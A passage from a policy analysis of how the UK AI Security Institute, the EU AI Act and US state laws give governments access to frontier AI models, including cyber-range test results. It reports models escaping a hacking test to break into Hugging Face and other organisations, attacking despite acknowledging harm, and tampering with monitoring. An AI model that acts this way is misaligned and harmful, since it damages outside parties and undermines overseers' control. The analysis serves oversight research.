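Ministers do not seem to have decided how far to regulate. Earlier that month, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how strict its rules should be and which risks they should cover. In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that frontier development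 is concentrated in the United States and China, so Britain can achieve little by legislating alone and might lose access to foreign models if it tried.

Reynolds could consistently hold this view and support the October clause, because a power to inspect a company when ministers see a reason is different from a duty to test every model. But his objection applies to both, since a developer could keep its best models from British customers to avoid inspections just as easily as to avoid compulsory tests.

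### The Zero Energy test

AISI's December 1, 2026 report on two OpenAI models is a good example of what voluntary access can produce. It concerns a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers build for a model to attack.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI had planted a weakness in each of its earlier ranges, so a success showed only that the model could follow a route the designers knew existed. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted route. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

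Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It follows many recommended defensive practices and runs software that automatically looks for signs of an attack. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research division's computers, and AISI gave it no further instructions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and press coverage of the longer technical report give these results:

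| Model | Outcome | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one run took the model 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

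Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that would be very high on a network designed to keep the model out. The count for GPT-6 Astra covers only the runs that finished. If other runs stopped because the model was stuck, leaving them out would overstate the model's success rate.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the many limits AISI listed on what the test shows. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. The simulated company had no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms. Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most real organisations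 rely heavily on cloud services.

The network was also misconfigured, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. This is probably the most serious of the limits, because it removed a stage of the attack that a real intruder would have to complete. It can't easily explain the gap between the models, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time.

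Other limits mean the tests may understate what the models can do. AISI noted that a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guiding it might improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

### What the result added to OpenAI's own rating

OpenAI rates the cyber abilities of its models under its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on dangerous capabilities. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High". In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for its forthcoming model Astra.

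A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

Zero Energy bears mainly on the second. The models had a goal but no instructions, the network was well defended, and AISI observed them forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The setup error weakens the evidence for the "beginning to end" part, and the target was easier than many real ones because it had no human defenders. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold, which seems fair given how much room the definition leaves for judgement.

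OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the model in mid-November, so AISI's report only confirmed the decision. The confirmation is still useful because outsiders would otherwise have only OpenAI's word for the rating, and OpenAI wrote both the scale and most of the tests. Independent testing would matter more if a developer rated a model too low, but in that case AISI could do no more than publish its disagreement.

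The test also shows how much depends on the safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around them, the released GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals, though OpenAI has other defences, including monitoring of high-risk accounts.

The British government could act on the result without any power over OpenAI. The NCSC told organisations to reassess whether they could withstand such attacks.

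AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI released the model within days. Charnock and colleagues recommend 20 business days for such testing. Four days would have left little time to repeat the runs after correcting the setup error.

### The restrictions of September 2026

On September 1, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for partners in Project Glasswing, but did not give AISI access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on a Financial Times report, similar American organisations did get access, and Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release testing.

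British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American AI companies. But a Cabinet Office spokesperson said publicly that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access quickly. It did not explain why AISI was not among the first to get access. The timing invited speculation because AISI had recently published an account of misconduct by Mythos 5 during a test in July. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not linked that account to AISI's lack of access.

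A more likely explanation emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to the models the two companies had launched on September 22 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna).

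A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official said the request was justified "because they're American companies" and described it as existing policy for every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far and that both companies declined to comment.

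The American reason is understandable. If a model can find flaws in software that runs power grids, a government would want to fix its own software first, and each additional tester adds some risk of a leak. But AISI is a close ally's research body and wants the models to find such flaws. The official's account of the policy is also hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had already finished with that model.

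The delay the White House asked for can have the same effect as a ban for a body that tests models before release. If American agencies received a nearly finished model ten days before launch and kept testing until the eighth day, AISI would have two days, not enough for even a few slow runs on a range like Zero Energy and a proper check of the results.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already lifted the restriction, so developers could again give AISI early access. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to questions from Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

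Later tests support the report. AISI examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November and has tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2.

### Does cooperation win better access?

The usual argument for leaving AISI without legal powers is that companies will show a research body things they would hide from a regulator. RUSI found this kind of reluctance among companies dealing with the EU's AI Office. AISI says its evaluations benefited from the private tools and safeguard details that Anthropic and OpenAI provided.

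Like AISI, CAISI isn't a regulator, but in the documents published with their 2026 models, developers credited only AISI with finding vulnerabilities. AISI's lack of legal powers may help it get access, but it can't fully explain what AISI finds. Its specialists' skill probably matters at least as much.

Anthropic has also continued to work with AISI after some unwelcome findings. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A critic could reply that AISI may soften or omit other findings to stay on good terms, and that outsiders would have trouble detecting this.

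The September episode shows a different weakness, which good relations with developers can't fix. Anthropic may have been willing to share Mythos 5.1, but it had lost its two best products to an American export order in June and had good reason to take a request from the White House seriously.

A British access law would help with a developer that was merely reluctant and wanted British customers. It would also give a company a respectable reason to refuse an informal American request. It would do much less against another export order, because the company would have to break American law, break British law or leave the British market, and Reynolds is right to worry that it would leave.

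Britain recovered its access through diplomacy, so an agreement with Washington may be more useful than a legal power to inspect models. The agreement could, for example, let AISI start testing no later than five working days after American agencies receive a model. The White House could still abandon it, but would have to do so openly, and AISI would not have to find out from a product launch that it had been left out.

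## The EU AI Act: a legal right to documents and models

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over documents about a general-purpose AI model and to let testers working for the Commission examine the model. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses, whereas CAISI and AISI can only ask for access. The Commission's AI Office handles most of the enforcement. By early December the Commission had sent developers several requests for information, but it does not appear to have formally demanded access to a model.

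### Which models the Act covers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their unusually powerful capabilities could cause widespread harm in the EU, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the amount that triggered the Biden reporting duty. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with comparable capabilities, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. American and Chinese developers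 have the same duties as European ones if their models are on the EU market.

The Act can apply to a developer's best model even if the developer never sells it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as on the market if the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk.

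This still leaves a gap, because a developer's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if that use is in the EU. If an American company's engineers used an unreleased model only in San Francisco, the company could argue that the Act did not apply. The argument would be weaker if its staff in Dublin also used it.

### What developers must do

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations, or of knowing that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may be due before training finishes. The Commission can therefore learn of a model months before its release. No published term of the American or British agreements guarantees such early notice. The developer can argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

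Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation covers the model's design, training process, data and computing use. For models with systemic risk, it also covers the developer's tests. Models with freely available weights are exempt unless they have systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect both the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

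### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify how thorough a test must be or how many days count as undue delay. Developers can look for that detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that choose to sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance another way.

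The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires each signatory to write a framework that explains how it will assess risks and when it would consider a risk too high to proceed. The framework must always cover four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. The signatory gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting the framework.

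For each model, the developer also sends the AI Office a Model Report with its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. A developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report and the AI Office trusts that it is acting in good faith. The AI Office could therefore receive its first detailed account of a dangerous model on launch day, whereas the American framework at least invites developers to show a model to the government beforehand.

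Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The developer chooses these evaluators and must give them "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues try to define that word more precisely with their levels AL1 to AL3.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident in which a model may have played a part:

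| Incident | Days after the developer learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 |

The Code sets a shorter reporting deadline for a power cut than for a death because it largely follows the deadlines that the Act sets for other high-risk AI systems. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

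The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral were among the first signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the original list.

### Requests for documents and access

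The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under Article 91, it may ask for the documentation a developer has to keep and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. The Commission must explain the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

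Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance. The AI Office can also evaluate a model without first asking for documents to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Either way, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluations.

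Article 92 mentions programming interfaces and source code as means of access, but not weights. The Commission supplied the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on July 20, 2026, and effective August 10. The regulation lets the Commission ask for the weights, for access to the servers that run the model, and for the ability to inspect and alter the model's state while using it. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see, which means at least AL3 access.

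The Commission may also set minimum speeds for access, so a developer can't comply by offering an interface so slow that a test would take months. It may make the developer stop logging what the testers do, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation, because the logs could show the developer the test questions. But the developer also uses logs to notice when someone is stealing its weights, so the limit on logging is likely to be one of the more contentious demands.

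Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. A strict ban might be impractical, because the private evaluators with the most experience of frontier models got much of it by working with developers. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

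### Measures, fines and the developer's rights

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. These stronger measures must be "necessary and appropriate", but the article does not require an evaluation first. If the developer offers suitable commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

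The Act calls all these steps requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores them. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. A developer might challenge such an order by arguing that the Act only lets the Commission *request* a restriction, and that procedural rules can't create a power to order one. No court seems to have considered this argument.

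Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives misleading information, refuses access or ignores a request to restrict a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must take into account any commitments the developer made under the Code.

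Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can generally see the unredacted file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the infringement to act. Each new request for information or access restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

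### A contested request for access

Suppose Larkfield, a fictional American developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, has signed the Code and begins work on a new model. The case might proceed like this:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 11, 2027 | Larkfield approves a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations, so it knows that the model will pass the threshold. |
| January 25 | It notifies the Commission at the end of the two weeks allowed. |
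| June 1 | It launches the model in the EU and sends the AI Office its Model Report. |
| June 21 | The scientific panel issues an alert that the model may be able to attack company networks without human help. |
| July 5 | The Commission requests full records of Larkfield's cyber tests by July 26. Larkfield sends summaries. |
| September 6 | After consulting the AI Board, the Commission demands access to the model by September 20. |
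| October 4 | Larkfield has not provided the access, so the Commission opens proceedings. |
| November 8 | The Commission sends its preliminary findings. |
| November 29 | This is the earliest date on which the Commission can close the period for Larkfield's reply. |

The law sets the notification deadline, the launch-day deadline for the report and the minimum time for the final reply. The Commission would choose the other dates, and could have demanded access immediately after the panel's alert.

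The Commission wants a version of the model without safeguards, direct access to the weights on Larkfield's servers, and no logging. Larkfield offers the public version through its ordinary interface, although that version might refuse the hacking tasks.

Larkfield's lawyers would have some reasonable arguments. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and a tester can measure hacking ability quite well without the weights. They could also point out that one of the Commission's experts worked for a rival eight months earlier, and that Larkfield needs some record of who opens its most valuable files. The Commission might accept a compromise in which Larkfield removes the safeguards and runs the model on its own servers, while an independent security company keeps the logs. But objecting to one part of the request would not justify withholding the rest.

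Larkfield could also challenge the demand in the EU courts, but the demand would stay in force unless Larkfield separately persuaded a judge to suspend it.

Larkfield's maximum fine is 3% of its €20 billion turnover, or €600 million, which is about eleven days of revenue. For a developer with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum would be €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its turnover. A company with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to 15% of its turnover.

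A rich developer might be willing to risk such a fine, but probably not a restriction on sales in the EU. It could find delay more attractive. By November 29, Larkfield's model has been on sale for six months and the Commission has tested nothing. OpenAI took less than three months to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, so Larkfield might have replaced the disputed model by then. Unless the developer cooperates or the Commission uses interim measures, the Commission could easily finish an evaluation after most customers have switched to a newer model.

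### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act, including duties for users of some high-risk systems, but not these powers. However, for models already on the market before August 2025, the powers apply only from August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

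The Commission still prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests also covered copyright.

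The Commission titled each request a "simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request without penalty. But Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91.

The Commission has given much of its attention to the summer's security incidents. During tests, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and then sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included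 whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on September 11 that the Commission could also take a tougher step and recall models in extreme cases. He said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions instead. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers ask the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and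 removal from the market. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own statements, which the EU needs the capacity to check.

The EU has obtained one of Anthropic's Mythos models, but apparently not through its powers under the AI Act. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen said in June that access would become mandatory from August where necessary. By then Anthropic had offered a Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On September 10 the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, three months after selected partners received it. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA had received GPT-6 Astra earlier.

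Neither the Commission nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly that the AI Office has its own access to Mythos. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so the results may reach the office that way. Anthropic may have been more willing to share the model with ENISA than with the AI Office, because ENISA can't fine it. The Commission's new powers may also have encouraged Anthropic to agree, but the talks began before August, so the timing is weak evidence of that. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 nine days before the Commission's announcement, so ENISA was testing a model that already had a successor.

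### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The security incidents have exposed serious uncertainty about what the Act covers. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Constantin reports that lawyers have argued the Commission therefore has no authority over the tests in which models attacked outside organisations.

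The exclusion gives developers a good argument that the Act doesn't apply to an experiment on an unreleased model, even if the experiment goes badly wrong. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned test outside the laboratory. An escape from a simulated network is an accident, so it doesn't fit the definition well.

Other parts of the Act support the Commission's reading. A developer may have to notify the Commission of a model that is still in training, and Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale. Both rules would make much less sense if the Act had no effect until launch. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, but they are not legally binding, and the Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative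 interpretation. OpenAI reportedly notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, although a careful company might do that without accepting that it had to.

The Commission probably has a stronger legal case for requesting documents than for demanding access to an unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market, and how a company contains its experiments is relevant to whether it manages the risks of those models properly. If the court accepted the developers' reading, the Commission could know for months that a powerful model was in training and still have no right to test it until the developer put it on the market.

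## California and New York: reporting duties without access to the model

California and New York make frontier developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report certain incidents to a state office. Neither state can make a developer hand over a model for testing. California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act starts a year later, so nearly all experience with these duties comes from California. In the first test of SB 53, state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report its models' attack on Hugging Face.

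### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have required annual outside audits. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, sets out two levels of duty. The lower level applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the Biden reporting duty. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The higher level applies only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

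A company that found a more efficient way to train could build a leading model below the computing threshold and have no reporting duties to the state. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, which only the legislature can change.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or the model's escape from human control. The framework must cover, among other things, the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities,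 its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use.

The bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In effect, each developer writes the rules that the state can then enforce against it. A developer can also weaken its rules if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers might well do so. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines.

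When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. For smaller companies, this contains little more than the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can include all this in the system card they would probably publish anyway. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

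Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public does not see these summaries. They are probably the most valuable information California gets, because they can cover models that nobody outside the company has used. But the law requires a summary of "any assessment" and sets no minimum for how thorough the assessment must be. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, Institute for Law & AI, 2026) warns that a duty of this kind can encourage companies to assess less carefully, or not at all.

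All frontier developers, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The form requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

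### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their managers about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to each person who makes one.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The San Francisco Public Press criticised this definition for leaving out thousands of junior staff, freelancers and outside partners. Other employees can still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves. However, an engineer outside the safety team who sees something dangerous but apparently legal has weaker protection.

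Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and they are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that barely qualifies as large, whereas fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of turnover. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for smaller ones that fail to report.

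SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A vendor agreement with the Pentagon could therefore, in principle, override a duty to report information to California.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, she signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it moved the law much closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same thresholds and the same definition of a critical safety incident. The main differences concern deadlines and the powers of the supervising office:

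| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Supervising office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
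| Timing of internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to |
| Power to add reporting duties | None in the Act | Yes, by regulation |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the Act |

When the reporting period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a developer finds evidence in its logs on March 1 that a model has tampered with its monitoring in a way that would have to be reported, and engineers confirm it on March 20. New York could expect a report by March 4. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on March 20 and had until April 4 to report it.

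California and New York have nearly identical framework requirements, but New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase missing from California's text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the requirements identical. New York also requires large developers to file a statement of ownership and contacts every two years and to pay for the office that supervises them. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

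Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It defines a critical safety incident the same way the other two states do. Particle News reported that the bill gave developers 72 hours to notify the state's emergency agency and attorney general of an incident. The important addition, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), is that large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they comply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the audit and framework requirements start on January 1, 2028, and the whistleblower rules a year earlier.

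No other state appears to have gone as far. Virginia has passed a law on independent verification of AI, but it only requires officials to study the idea (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Lawmakers told Capitol News Illinois that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so developers will probably follow these laws nationwide unless Congress overrides them.

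### What the states cannot check

The Office of Emergency Services can compare a developer's summary with its published framework and its earlier summaries. But SB 53 does not let the office run the model, read the company's logs or send in an expert, and the RAISE Act does not give New York's office these rights either. Neither office can order the company to stop using the model if a summary is alarming.

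New York's office has somewhat more power to get information. Large developers must name contacts who will answer its questions, and the office can make rules that require more information after an incident. That rulemaking power covers "reporting or publication requirements", so it would be hard to interpret as a right to test a model.

Both states penalise large developers for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This gives companies a reason to be careful, but the state has to find out that a statement is false before it can impose a penalty. A whistleblower or an outside evaluator might reveal it. The attorney general can also use general investigative powers, as California's did in 2026 when he subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over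 incidents involving its AI models*). A subpoena can produce far more information than a quarterly summary, but an attorney general usually issues one after already suspecting a problem.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering public bodies to verify their claims. The statute provides much more for company-designed risk management than for public verification. The report concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, and that the state has yet to settle how much detail frameworks should include.

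The states may also struggle to get information to people who could use it. California's office may share incident reports with the federal government, but the law's list of what it may share omits the internal-use summaries. A summary that showed a sudden jump in hacking ability might therefore never reach CAISI. New York allows its office to share both incident reports and summaries.

### Filings and enforcement in 2026

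Nobody outside the state government can count California's filings, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised, aggregated information about incidents in January 2027. At a hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

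Published frameworks are easier to check, and they led to the first public accusation of a breach. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long stretches without human direction, and that this model had not shown that ability. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, accused OpenAI of refusing to admit that it had not followed its plan.

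OpenAI's reading may have been correct, but the dispute shows a perverse incentive in the law. Precise promises are easier to break than vague ones, so a developer worried about penalties could write a looser framework, and California would have no standard to enforce against it.

In the larger case, which concerns Hugging Face, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation over the summer and sued OpenAI on November 16. He accuses the company of making AI agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately ..." users (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*).

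A case about weak safeguards could be brought even if OpenAI did not have to report the breach. SB 53 also penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, and it leaves in force other state laws that may allow larger remedies.

### Why the Hugging Face breach was not reportable

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Goyal and colleagues agree that it fell outside SB 53. An incident qualifies if it fits any one of four categories:

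| Category in SB 53 | The Hugging Face breach | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The models carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, but the damage was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
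| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The models escaped from a hacking test and broke into another company | Disputed |

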